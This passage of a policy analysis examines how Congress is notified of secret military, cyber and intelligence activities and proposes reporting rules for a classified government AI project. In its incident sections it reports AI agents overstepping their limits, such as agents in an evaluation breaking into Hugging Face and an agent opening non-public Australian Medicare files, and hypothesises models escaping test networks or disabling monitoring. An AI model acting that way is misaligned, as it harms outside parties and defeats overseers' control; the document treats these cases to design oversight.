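The activity itself can stay secret under these tests. A commando team could secretly scout a beach before an invasion, for example, because everyone would later know who had invaded. The negotiators also applied the tests to each agency separately. If the CIA secretly helped with a military operation, its help could be a covert action even though the operation was not.

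For work done long before any fighting, the negotiators expected the exclusion to depend mostly on whether the work was "routine support". The Congressional Research Service quotes examples that the Senate committee had given in 1990. The committee considered it routine to supply maps, false documents or foreign currency, or to rent a house from an owner who didn't know its purpose. It did not consider secretly recruiting or training foreigners to help with an operation routine, because that was already an attempt to influence events abroad.

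### How the exclusion grew

The Pentagon calls early work of this kind "operational preparation of the environment" and treats it as a traditional military activity. Its definition covers activities in "likely or potential operational areas", which is looser than the 1991 test because an area can be a potential site of operations before anyone has approved planning for hostilities there. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon includes in this category the secret recruiting and influence that the Senate committee considered covert action.

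In 2009, the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon used the label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". It found no clear guidelines for deciding which operations counted as intelligence activities. The committee was defending its own jurisdiction, so it had a reason to read the exclusion narrowly. But it repeated the complaint in 2016, when the other party controlled the House, which suggests the dispute was not simply partisan.

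The word "traditional" is especially hard to apply to hacking. In 2011, a congressional committee acknowledged that there was little precedent for what counted as a traditional military activity in cyberspace, according to the emptywheel blog post *Congress to DOD You Must Start Briefing Us on Cyberwar Now* (2011).

Congress settled the question in 2018 by declaring that secret military cyber activity counts as traditional military activity. The rule, in section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*), covers activities that the government never intends to acknowledge. They can be part of a military plan made in anticipation of hostilities, or simply be "as directed by the President or the Secretary". They can also be carried out to deter attacks on the United States or support information operations.

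Section 394 keeps only one of the three tests from 1991, the link to the military. A military hacking operation can influence conditions abroad, hide the American role and have no connection to any expected war, and still fall outside the definition of covert action. Congress chose this result, and in exchange it requires the secretary of defense to brief the defense committees every quarter on military cyber activities, including secret ones.

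### One raid under two laws

In May 2011, Navy commandos killed Osama bin Laden at his compound in Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service lists the raid as an acknowledged covert action and cites Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director, who described it as a covert action under a military chain of command.

The raid could arguably have passed the 1991 tests for a traditional military activity. Military personnel carried it out under a military commander, American forces were already fighting al-Qaeda, and President Obama announced the result within hours. The choice of legal authority therefore determined which rules on notice applied. As a covert action, the raid required a presidential finding, which the president had to report to the intelligence committees or, in extraordinary circumstances, to a smaller group of congressional leaders. If it had been a traditional military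 activity, oversight would have fallen to the Armed Services committees, which the Pentagon generally tells about secret operations after they begin.

In this case, the administration chose the category with the stricter approval process, so officials don't always pick a label to avoid Congress. But the covert action label can also reduce the number of legislators who are notified. Cumming explains that in 1991 Congress let the president limit notice to eight congressional leaders for covert actions but not for other intelligence activities. An administration could therefore prefer either label, depending on whom it wanted to keep uninformed.

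### The case for the exclusion

The executive branch has a good argument that commanders need a settled rule. A unit preparing for combat does many small things in secret, such as storing equipment or buying vehicles. If any of these actions might need the president's signature, lawyers from several agencies would have to agree on its category before the unit could act.

The negotiators of the 2018 law accepted this argument for cyber operations. They wrote that doubts about covert action had limited the Pentagon, outside areas of active fighting, to proposing operations it could carry out openly, on computers traceable to the United States. They saw no reason to allow secret activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in computer networks, and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the matter.

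Supporters of the exclusion can also point out that it doesn't remove military activities from congressional oversight. The Armed Services committees oversee traditional military activities however secret they are. The intelligence and defense committees also share members. The House intelligence committee includes a member from each House defense committee, and the Senate intelligence committee includes a member of each party from each Senate defense committee.

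The need for a settled rule supports a clear exclusion, but not necessarily a broad one. The second argument works only if another committee hears about the activity. The House intelligence committee said in 2009 that this often did not happen with secret intelligence-gathering that the Pentagon labeled operational preparation. The intelligence committees did not hear of it because of the label, and the defense committees could not be expected to supervise intelligence work outside their jurisdiction.

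### Duties that apply whatever the label

The U.S. Congress has responded partly by requiring notice of particular kinds of operation, even if the government calls them traditional military activities. Section 130f of Title 10, added in 2013, requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees in writing of "sensitive military operations", now within 48 hours afterward. These are operations to kill or capture specific people, defend American forces or their foreign partners, or rescue someone from hostile foreign forces.

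The exclusions in section 130f have changed repeatedly. The original version excluded theaters of major hostilities. In 2016, Congress substituted "a declared theater of active armed conflict", and in 2018 it named Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq instead. These exclusions saved the Pentagon from reporting every raid in a war that Congress already knew about, but they exempted operations in the places where American forces were doing much of their fighting. Congress deleted the list of countries in 2021.

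That last change left an error in another part of section 130f, which requires notice when the Pentagon makes a foreign force eligible for American protection but refers to a paragraph that no longer exists. A committee could reasonably argue that the duty survives, but an official reluctant to give notice could use the error to dispute it.

Section 130f still covers only operations under Title 10, so its 48-hour notice requirement would not have applied to the bin Laden raid, which was a covert action. But the secretary must periodically brief the defense committees on personnel and equipment that support such operations under the intelligence laws. The section also excludes secret scouting and intelligence-gathering that involve no killing, capture, defense or rescue, so much of what the House committee complained about could still go unreported under it.

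In 2017, the U.S. Congress added section 395, which requires written notice to the defense committees when the armed forces carry out a "sensitive" offensive or defensive cyber operation. To count as sensitive, an operation must target a foreign terrorist organization or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also carry at least a medium risk on one of several measures, such as political retaliation or detection, or result in at least medium "collateral effects", meaning unintended harm. The secretary can add other operations that seem appropriate.

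The risk test depends largely on the military's own forecasts. If planners rate every risk as low, section 395 requires notice only if officials determine that the operation results in medium or high collateral effects, or the secretary chooses to give it. An operation that planners thought unlikely to provoke retaliation could therefore go unreported even if it did provoke some. An operation against a criminal gang with no ties to terrorists or a foreign government also seems to fall outside the section. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 will not change the oversight of certain cyber operations, particularly those that prepare the way for a conventional attack.

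Section 396 covers cyber weapons. Every quarter, the secretary must send the defense committees the combined results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons. The secretary must also notify the committees within 48 hours when anyone uses such a capability as a weapon after a military department has approved that use under international law. Read literally, the 48-hour rule leaves out unapproved uses, which Congress would have even more reason to want to know about.

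Sections 395 and 396 both exclude covert actions, as well as training exercises to which every affected country has consented. The exclusion for covert actions is fairly safe, because section 3093 requires them to be reported to the intelligence committees instead. An AI statute could likewise allow an exclusion only where another law requires notice of the same event to another committee.

Neither section would cover the March checkpoint, because the Energy Department runs the example project and these duties apply to the military. Even if the Pentagon ran it, breaking into a test network would not be an operation against a foreign target. The quarterly summary of legal reviews might not include the checkpoint either, since officials could say they intended a general-purpose model for research rather than as a weapon.

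### Exclusions an AI statute might contain

An agency that could not stop Congress from passing an AI notification statute might still ask for exclusions for research prototypes, commercial products, contractor-owned systems or routine support. It would probably have a sensible reason for each one.

Excluding research prototypes avoids wasting time on notices about the many small models scientists train that fail or turn out to be uninteresting. But the example project never releases a model and always has another checkpoint in training, so the director could call every checkpoint a prototype for as long as the project lasted, even one that staff had relied on for months.

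Congress could limit the exclusion to models that only testers use and that were trained with less than a certain amount of compute. It could also end a model's exclusion as soon as the model showed a listed ability. The 1991 negotiators set a similar limit on what counted as traditional counterintelligence. They accepted that double agents might influence a foreign military's plans, but said that an operation meant to cause major changes in a country's defense policy would not count as traditional.

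**Commercial products.** Congress doesn't need a notice each time an office buys a writing assistant, and the public can already find out a good deal about products anyone can buy. However, the Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies, so this exclusion could remove nearly all of them from the statute. It could also hide from Congress the changes officials make to a model after buying it. If an agency trained a commercial model further on classified hacking data and removed its safeguards, the result might be much more dangerous than the version on sale, but officials could still call it a commercial product.

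A narrower exclusion would cover only a product that the agency uses unchanged, with the same safeguards that other customers get. Any further training or special access would bring the model back under the statute. An unchanged product could still warrant notification if officials let it select targets, so the exclusion should not apply to triggers based on how the government uses a model.

A company that does only some of its work for the government has a fair claim to keep its private research out of government reports, and excluding contractor-owned systems would protect that research. But contractors also operate the laboratories that train the example project's models. If the next contract gave them ownership of the weights, the statute might no longer cover any of the project, even if the model, staff and source of funding stayed the same.

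The law on covert action deals with this problem better. Like the standing duty to inform, section 3093 covers work that others carry out for an agency. The president's finding must also state whether outside parties will play a significant part. In its report on the 1991 law, the Senate Intelligence Committee explained that one purpose was to make the president specifically approve the use of private parties and foreign countries outside normal government controls. An AI statute could similarly cover any model that the government pays for, directs or uses for secret work, whoever owns it.

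**Routine support.** An agency that supplies electricity, repairs computers or rents out data storage shouldn't have to notify Congress about every model that benefits. But if the Energy Department lent the March checkpoint to the National Security Agency, which used it to plan a break-in at a foreign ministry, the department could describe the loan as technical support for another agency and so avoid notifying Congress.

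The 1991 Senate report offers a useful test for such cases. The president's finding did not have to name agencies that gave only minor help to a covert action. The committee's examples were refueling aircraft, maintaining equipment and sharing secure communications, and it limited them to help that agencies routinely give each other for other purposes. It also said the nature of the help mattered, rather than the number of employees involved. Under this test, supplying electricity would count as routine help, but supplying a model that planned the break-in would not, even if only one engineer was involved.

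However, the test could weaken as AI becomes more common, because each loan would make the next one seem more ordinary. A loan that seemed extraordinary in March might happen every week by December, and officials could then argue that it had become routine. A statute could avoid this by listing the services that count as routine support and stating that access to a model is never one of them.

Several narrow exclusions can still create a large gap, because an official needs only one that fits. If the statute covered contractor-owned models and commercial products but had a loose exclusion for prototypes, the director could use that exclusion to avoid reporting any milestone. The Senate committee removed a vague qualification from the intelligence reporting duty in 1991 partly because such wording could "invite evasion".

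Congress could also require a program's record of borderline cases to list each use of an exclusion. The agency could then send the committees a quarterly report, modeled on section 396's summary of legal reviews, with a count of the models left out under each exclusion and a short description of the most capable one. If the example project listed its strongest checkpoint as a research prototype four quarters in a row, committee staff could ask who was using it.

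## Incidents as distinct from milestones

Even if a statute sensibly excluded research prototypes from reports on test scores, a prototype could still cause harm. A spy could steal its weights, or the prototype could attack a computer outside the project. Both events would be incidents rather than milestones, because the project's managers wouldn't have planned them. An incident that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss.

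In the example project, the March hacking result is a milestone because staff scheduled the test and knew the checkpoint might pass it. If the checkpoint had left the test network and copied files from a hospital, that would have been an incident. If a firewall had stopped it from leaving the network, that would have been a near miss.

### Why one clause fits both badly

Congress can require 30 days' notice before officials use a new checkpoint, but officials can't give advance notice of an incident such as a theft. They can also report a test result fully, because staff have the logs and can repeat the test. Just after an incident, officials may not know how the model got out, what it reached or whether it has stopped, and some of what they believe will be wrong. They would have a good reason to delay if a statute required a complete account, but legislators might never receive a correction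 if it required only a quick notice.

Officials also have different reasons to stay silent about incidents than about milestones. A director may be glad to report a strong test score because it helps justify the budget. After an incident, the person who knows most may be the engineer who misconfigured the network, and the official who signs the notice may have approved the setup.

Senator Gillibrand's SAM AI bill, which preceded the one she proposed with Senator Banks, puts both kinds of event in one definition. The text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) lists evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action, which are incidents, alongside abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, which a planned test might reveal. The definition covers such behavior only if it "was not previously disclosed to the Department" of Defense. That limit makes sense for an ability, which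 the department may need to hear about only once. But a company that had already disclosed one evasion of safeguards could argue that it didn't have to report the next, even if the next was much worse.

### Major cyber incidents

Federal agencies already have to tell Congress about their most serious computer security failures. Section 3554 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Federal agency responsibilities*) requires an agency to notify several committees of a "major incident" within seven days of having "a reasonable basis to conclude" that one has occurred. The seven days start even if the agency isn't certain and its head hasn't made a formal determination.

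The agency must send additional information within a reasonable period after discovering it. This includes a summary of the threat, the damage and the response, and whether the affected systems met security requirements at the time. An annual report describes each major incident and gives the total number of incidents, including minor ones. The law covers systems that contractors run for an agency, so it would apply to the laboratories in the example project.

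Congress left the definition of a major incident under section 3554 to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. Under the office's guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, civil liberties or public safety. Unauthorized access to the personal data of 100,000 or more people also counts. An agency applying this second test only has to count the people affected rather than predict harm, although the count may take weeks.

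An agency can miss the deadline for notifying Congress by failing to recognize that an incident is major. In 2015, a departing employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, took sensitive personal data. The agency's inspector general found that the agency had reasonable grounds to call the incident major by December 2, so the notice was due on December 9. The agency told Congress on February 26, 2016, after the inspector general had objected. Without an inspector general who could see the incident files, Congress might never have learned of the breach.

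If someone stole the example project's weights, section 3554 would probably require notice, because the weights are information held on an agency's behalf and their theft could harm national security. The law less clearly requires notice if the model attacks someone else. If an agent broke into a hospital's network without damaging any Energy Department computers, the department could argue that the security incident was the hospital's.

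### Nuclear accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors and many medical and industrial uses of radioactive material, reports "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Abnormal occurrence reports* (2021) defines these as unscheduled events that the commission considers "significant from the standpoint of public health or safety". The commission has published more precise criteria, under which, for example, an unintended exposure counts if it gives an adult 25 rem or more of radiation in a year, five times the normal annual limit for workers.

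Each report must give the event's date, place, nature, probable consequences and causes, and any action to prevent a repeat. According to Justia's copy of the section, the commission must also publicize the date, place, nature and probable consequences as widely as reasonably possible within 15 days of learning of the event. It must publicize the causes and remedies when that information becomes available. Congress can therefore learn of an accident from the news.

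Congress receives the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* only once a year, under a 1995 law that the report cites as the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act. An accident at the start of a fiscal year would appear in a report written after that year ended. This delay does little harm when the public already knows the main facts. A classified AI program would issue no public notice, so an annual report could leave legislators unaware of an incident for more than a year.

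The advantage of the nuclear model is that a regulator, rather than the plant's operator, decides whether an event was significant. The law also preserves the courts' authority to review that decision. But the commission can only judge events it hears about, so its reports depend on hospitals and plant operators admitting their mistakes. In the example project, the Energy Department would both run the project and decide whether an event was significant.

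Two narrower laws already require the Energy Department to report accidents to Congress. One, the U.S. Code's *Notification of nuclear criticality and non-nuclear incidents*, covers accidental nuclear chain reactions and other incidents in certain programs. The department must notify the relevant committees within 15 days of an incident that injures or kills someone or shuts down all or part of a facility. These triggers are easy to verify. However, an accident that could have killed people but hurt no one need not be reported if the facility stays open, so a manager could sometimes avoid notice by not shutting it down.

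The other law covers the Hanford site in Washington State, which holds waste from producing nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *Notification regarding air release of radioactive or hazardous material* applies when that waste causes a release into the air above legal limits. The secretary of energy must tell the defense committees within two business days of hearing about the release. According to an earlier copy of the section, the secretary must also brief them within seven business days. The secretary, who would also oversee the example project, therefore already has a two-stage duty, though for a much simpler kind of event.

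### Rules for AI incidents

The most detailed federal proposal is in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Section 1502 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version reported to the House in June, would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents. An event would count if an AI system did any of the following:

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
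- operated outside its authorized limits
- materially degraded a mission's performance in real or realistic conditions
- failed to respond when an operator tried to disengage it
- could foreseeably have caused significant harm
- raised "concerns regarding system control and autonomy"

This definition includes near misses, and it applies during development and testing as well as in use. But each item in it describes something the AI system does, and a model does nothing unusual when a spy copies its weights. The program also covers vulnerabilities, so staff might have to report the weakness the spy exploited, but the bill doesn't clearly require them to report the theft itself.

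Staff and contractors would promptly report incidents to an official chosen by the secretary of defense. That official would decide whether each case needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide case, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. The bill would also protect people who report in good faith from retaliation based solely on the report, because the engineer who made a mistake may be the only person who knows about it.

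Congress would receive much less. From 2027 through 2031, the secretary would send the defense committees an annual report giving the number of incident reports, the main trends and the corrective actions. The annual report would have to describe an individual incident only if it killed or physically harmed a member of one of five armed services. If a software failure caused a drone to kill civilians, or a model escaped onto an outside network, the incident could be included in the total without being described.

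*Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026), from Jacobs's office, reports that the program was part of the defense bill the House passed on July 22, 2026. Jacobs and two colleagues also introduced it as a separate bill, which gives it another route if the defense bill fails. The obstacles to the defense bill have little to do with AI. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on their chamber's version in a 50 to 46 vote, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

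In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version of the bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in early January, legislators will have to introduce the program again.

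The Banks–Gillibrand bill sets firmer deadlines for contractors, of 72 hours and seven days. But Vincent reports that the secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations, so the deadlines would not bind anyone immediately. Another bill would set up voluntary reporting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, according to House Science Committee Republicans' summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

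California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The emergency services office sends the legislature an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

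The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident must lead to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights, so the definition does not cover near misses. The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems send an incomplete report and complete it later.

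Most of these reports stop at the executive, at least for months:

| Rule | Who receives the first report | When legislators must hear of a single incident |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cyber law | Government cyber officials and committees of Congress | Within seven days, if it is major |
| Nuclear abnormal occurrences | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | In the next annual report |
| Hanford air releases | Defense committees | Within two business days |
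| House AI incident program (proposed) | Pentagon official | In the next annual report, if it killed or hurt a service member |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill (proposed) | Defense Department | The contractor's deadlines apply only to its report to the department |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency services office, or another appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | No deadline, only an annual anonymized summary |
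| EU AI Act | AI Office or national authorities | No deadline |

Copying the proposed Pentagon program into a statute for the Energy Department would improve the department's knowledge of its own failures, but legislators would usually learn only how many had occurred.

### Severity and the Hugging Face breach

AI systems make small errors constantly, so a statute needs a severity test to separate these from events that legislators should hear about at once. Any good test should include the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 agents had taken part. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to change a major AI bill because of the breach.

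Several existing tests might have missed the breach. Breaking into a company's computers rarely injures anyone, so the criticality law would have applied only if someone had shut down a facility. An official could also have argued that an attack on a software company was not significant for public health or safety. The budget office's test, which requires demonstrable harm to national security or another listed interest, might have covered the breach, but lawyers could have debated the harm for weeks.

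The House bill's phrase about operating outside authorized limits would have covered the breach immediately, since nobody had authorized the agents to attack an outside company. But it would also cover a chatbot that answers a cooking question when the Pentagon has approved it only for payroll questions. If every such error required a notice to Congress, the important ones would be hard to find.

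A better test would list specific events instead of depending on how much harm they did. A statute could require notice whenever a government model gained unauthorized access to an outside system, had its weights stolen, or disabled its monitoring outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. Death, serious injury and major property damage should also count, however the model caused them. The Hugging Face breach would have met this test as soon as anyone knew what the agents had done, but the chatbot's cooking advice would not have.

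The duty to report near misses also needs a limit, because a well-run project may block hundreds of unauthorized connections a day, and each one could in theory have led to a break-in. Congress could require notice only when a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented one of the listed events. The director would then have to tell the committees if the checkpoint got past two barriers before the last firewall stopped it, but the project would only record an attempt that the first barrier stopped.

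### The Australian Medicare files

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event.

Most of the delay came before the company discovered the access. Depending on which day in August it did so, discovery took 44 to 74 days and reporting took another 10 to 40. A rule requiring notice within seven days of discovery would have brought the report forward by three to 33 days. To shorten the delay before discovery, a statute would have to require staff to review the logs of what their agents do.

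The event's severity also depended on facts that may take time to establish, such as how many people's records the files contained and whether the agent copied anything. Under a threshold of 100,000 people's data, officials might have to count the records before knowing whether they had to give notice. A test based on unauthorized access to an outside system would require notice regardless of the number of records.

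The government learned of the incident on September 10, but a rule for companies can't ensure that parliament is told as well. That would require a separate duty on a minister to notify parliament once the government receives the company's report. With a seven-day limit, the minister would have had to notify parliament by September 17, 91 days after the agent opened the files.

If the agent had belonged to the example project, the Energy Department would have been at fault for opening an ally's health files, and no one else in the United States would have known. The director might prefer to resolve the matter quietly with Australia. Unless the department had a duty to report incidents, Congress might hear about it first from the Australian government, or not at all.

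### A short notice and a full report

Congress could deal with uncertain early facts by requiring two documents. The agency would send a one-page notice within a few days of having a reasonable basis to think that a listed incident had occurred. The notice would have to state what happened, which model was involved, how staff discovered the incident, whether it was continuing, what they had done so far and which important facts they didn't yet know. Within a fixed period, such as 60 days, the agency would send a full report on the causes, damage and remedies, and correct any errors in the notice.

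A law on cyber emergencies uses a similar division. When the secretary of homeland security declares a significant cyber incident, the U.S. Code's *Notification and reporting* requires immediate notice to the relevant committees. The notice must identify the perpetrator only "if known", so the secretary can send it before the investigation ends. The Code also requires a fuller report within 180 days. The weakness of this approach for an AI statute is that the secretary doesn't have to notify the committees unless he or she declares an incident.

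An AI statute should allow honest mistakes in the short notice, or lawyers will delay the notice until they have checked every sentence. It should also require an update if officials learn something important before the full report, for example that a model they thought they had contained was still running elsewhere. The statute could borrow the House bill's protection for people who report in good faith, and let an engineer report to an inspector when the director made the mistake.

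A separate trigger could cover emergency measures. The U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* requires the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to notify four committees within one day of starting to use emergency powers. The AI equivalent might be an order to stop every agent in a project. Such an order has a date and an author, so a committee could easily check compliance. This trigger should only supplement the list of incidents, because otherwise a director could avoid notifying legislators by leaving the agents running.

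Experience with cyber incidents suggests that a severity test can keep reports to a manageable number if officials object that two documents for every incident would overwhelm the committees. Federal agencies had 32,211 information security incidents in fiscal year 2023, according to the budget office's report, and 11 of them were major. That is about one in 2,900, and less than one a month for the whole government.

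The number may be low partly because agencies are reluctant to call an incident major, as the deposit insurer's case suggests. AI agents could also produce serious incidents more often than ordinary computer systems do, especially in a project that trains them to hack. But if one secret project sent a committee a notice every week, the committee would benefit from knowing that incidents were so frequent, and it could ask the director why the safeguards kept failing.

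The agency could add a table of smaller incidents to its quarterly report on exclusions. The table could give the number of each kind, the number of near misses and a sentence on the most serious case the agency decided not to report separately.

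## When the clock starts and how long it runs

The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had seven days to tell Congress about its 2015 data breach, counted from when it had reasonable grounds to call the breach major, and it gave notice 79 days late. If the seven days had begun when the agency decided to call the breach major, the same notice might have been on time.

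### Four starting points

A statute can start the reporting period when the event happens, when the first employee learns of it, when someone has "reasonable cause to believe" it has happened, or when a senior official makes a determination. Suppose Congress gives the example project seven days to report a listed hacking ability. A test of the latest checkpoint ends on March 2, and an engineer reads the result on March 4. On March 9 the engineer repeats the test, gets the same result and sends it to a review board, where it waits until the director makes a formal determination on April 20.

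| Starting point | Date | Notice due | Days from test to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test ends | March 2 | March 9 | 7 |
| The engineer reads the result | March 4 | March 11 | 9 |
| A repeat test gives reasonable cause | March 9 | March 16 | 14 |
| The director makes a determination | April 20 | April 27 | 56 |

Starting the clock at the event leaves the least room for dispute, since the log shows when the test ended. This works for planned tests and for combat, because staff know when a test is running and troops will almost certainly notice an attack. The U.S. Code's *Report on hostilities involving United States Armed Forces* gives the president 48 hours from the incident to report an attack or hostilities. But an agency can't report an event that nobody has discovered. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn that its agent had opened the Australian Medicare files, so a seven-day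 deadline counted from the event would have passed more than five weeks before the company could report it.

Starting the clock when the first employee learns of the result avoids that problem but makes the date harder to prove. The engineer might have seen the result on March 4 without understanding it. Because the engineer works for a contractor, the statute would also have to treat the contractor's knowledge as the agency's. Staff might also put off reading a log if they knew that reading it would start the clock.

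Whether someone has "reasonable cause to believe" something depends on the evidence available, not on what anyone concluded from it. An inspector can therefore determine afterward when the standard was met, as the deposit insurer's inspector general did. The Nunn–McCurdy Act applies this standard to managers of weapons programs. According to the Congressional Research Service, a manager with reasonable cause to believe that costs have breached a threshold must immediately report to the service's acquisition executive, who decides whether a breach has occurred. If the manager reports in the middle of a quarter, Congress must receive notice within 45 days of that report. The 45 days include the time the executive takes to decide. Under a similar rule, the example project's review board would have had to finish by March 16.

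When the clock starts with a determination, a responsible official checks the facts before Congress hears anything, but that official also controls when the period begins. Directive 112's rule for intelligence activities sets the deadline at 14 days from the determination. Under that rule, the example project's notice would be due on May 4, 18 days later than under a 45-day deadline counted from the test.

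A period can also start with a report to someone else. Until 2023, the Pentagon had to tell the U.S. Congress about the theft, loss or release of a dangerous biological agent within 15 days of a notice to regulators. If that notice was late, Congress would hear late too, even if the Pentagon met its deadline.

### Deadlines in law

The rules below differ as much in when the clock starts as in how long it runs. Two of them, the Banks–Gillibrand bill and the EU's AI Act, require notice to the executive, not to legislators.

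| Deadline | Subject of the notice | What the period is counted from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | New special access program | The committees' receipt of the notice |
| 14 days before | Change in such a program's classification | The planned change, counting backward |
| 48 hours | Attack or hostilities involving American forces | The incident |
| 72 hours | Security incident at a Pentagon AI contractor (proposed) | The company's discovery |
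| Seven days | Major cyber incident at a federal agency | A reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred |
| 14 days | Significant intelligence activity or failure | The agency head's final determination |
| Two weeks | AI model above the EU's compute threshold | The model meeting the threshold, or the developer learning that it will |
| 45 days | Large rise in a weapon's unit cost | The end of the quarter, or the manager's report if it comes mid-quarter |
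| "Promptly" | Illegal intelligence activity | Not stated |
| "In a timely fashion" | Covert action begun without prior notice | Not stated |

Prior notice largely avoids disputes about the starting point because officials choose the date of the change and can count back from it. The last two rows cause the most trouble because an official can dispute both the starting point and the length.

### "Timely" notice and the Iran arms sales

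The 1980 intelligence law required a president who gave no prior notice of a covert operation to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of notice. In January 1986, CIA lawyers drafted a presidential finding to approve secret arms sales to Iran, which were intended partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. The first draft included the usual instruction to inform the committees. On January 3, Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, put that instruction in brackets and wrote in an order not to report, according to the congressional Iran-Contra report.

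President Reagan signed the finding on January 17. In it, he told the director of central intelligence not to inform Congress "until I otherwise direct" (Los Angeles Times, *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale*, 1987). The finding set no date for reconsidering the order.

Congress did not learn of the sales until the Lebanese magazine Ash-Shiraa exposed them on November 3 (Intel Today, *On This Day — Reagan Approves Covert Arms Sales to Iran*, 2019), 290 days after Reagan signed the finding. A CIA article discussed in Unredacted (2014) suggested several motives for a supposed Syrian leak to the magazine, including one connected with the kidnapping of a Syrian diplomat in Tehran. If that is right, Congress learned of the sales because of a dispute between Syria and Iran.

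The administration first denied the reports. On November 12, almost ten months after the January finding, it briefed four congressional leaders, according to the independent counsel's account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chapter 23*. The briefing was inaccurate because John Poindexter, the national security adviser, left out the support for arms sales before the finding and at times denied it. Congressional staff later concluded that the CIA had broken the law by taking part in a November 1985 shipment without written approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*.

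Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper wrote the Justice Department's defense of the delay, *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (December 17, 1986). He argued that the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" lets the president conduct foreign relations except where the Constitution or a law within Congress's listed powers sets a limit. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He considered secret negotiations and intelligence operations central to this power, and argued that any law infringing on it would be void. He therefore chose the reading of "timely" that left the president the most discretion, to avoid the question of whether the law was constitutional.

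On that reading, the president can wait until he judges that telling the committees will not endanger the operation. Cooper reasoned that a leak during an operation can do as much damage as a leak beforehand, so letting the president withhold prior notice would mean little if he had to give notice before the operation ended. He also thought that several related operations could count as one undertaking, which would delay notice further.

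His point about leaks is persuasive for a hostage rescue that will be over in days, but much less so for an effort with no planned end, since the president might never judge it safe to tell anyone. Senator Walter Huddleston, who sponsored the 1980 bill, had wanted notice "as soon as possible". He had also said that the president couldn't rely on the constitutional authority for withholding prior notice to withhold timely notice as well. Stansfield Turner, then the director of central intelligence, had testified that the executive should generally tell Congress about long-running activities when they start. Cooper considered these statements but did not think they limited the president.

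Cooper's use of *Curtiss-Wright* is also open to question. The president in that case was acting under a statute, so Justice Robert Jackson later treated the Court's broader remarks as unnecessary to its decision. Cooper acknowledged this objection but disagreed with it. He wrote in his first footnote that he was under urgent time pressure and had not attempted "a comprehensive analysis" of both sides. A version of the opinion at the Reagan Library cites an earlier memorandum of November 14. Both the opinion and the memorandum came after the magazine's story, so neither could have guided the original decision not to inform Congress.

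The dispute continued for several years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Hits Effort to Limit Executive Branch Secrecy*, Reagan issued a secret order in the fall of 1987 that let presidents withhold notice in unusual circumstances, and Cooper testified against notification bills that December.

Congress replied in 1991. It kept the words "in a timely fashion", but the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote in their report, though not in the law itself, that the phrase meant "within a few days". President George H. W. Bush said in a letter quoted by Cumming that he expected to give notice within a few days and would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority. The negotiators conceded that a statute could not stop a president from making such a claim. The exchange still narrowed the dispute, because a president who took more than a few days could no longer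 easily say that the statute allowed it.

The 1991 law also made delays easier to measure. A president who approves a covert action orally must put the finding in writing within 48 hours of the decision, and a finding can't authorize something that has already happened. Since 2010, the U.S. Code has required the president to record the date each member of Congress receives a finding.

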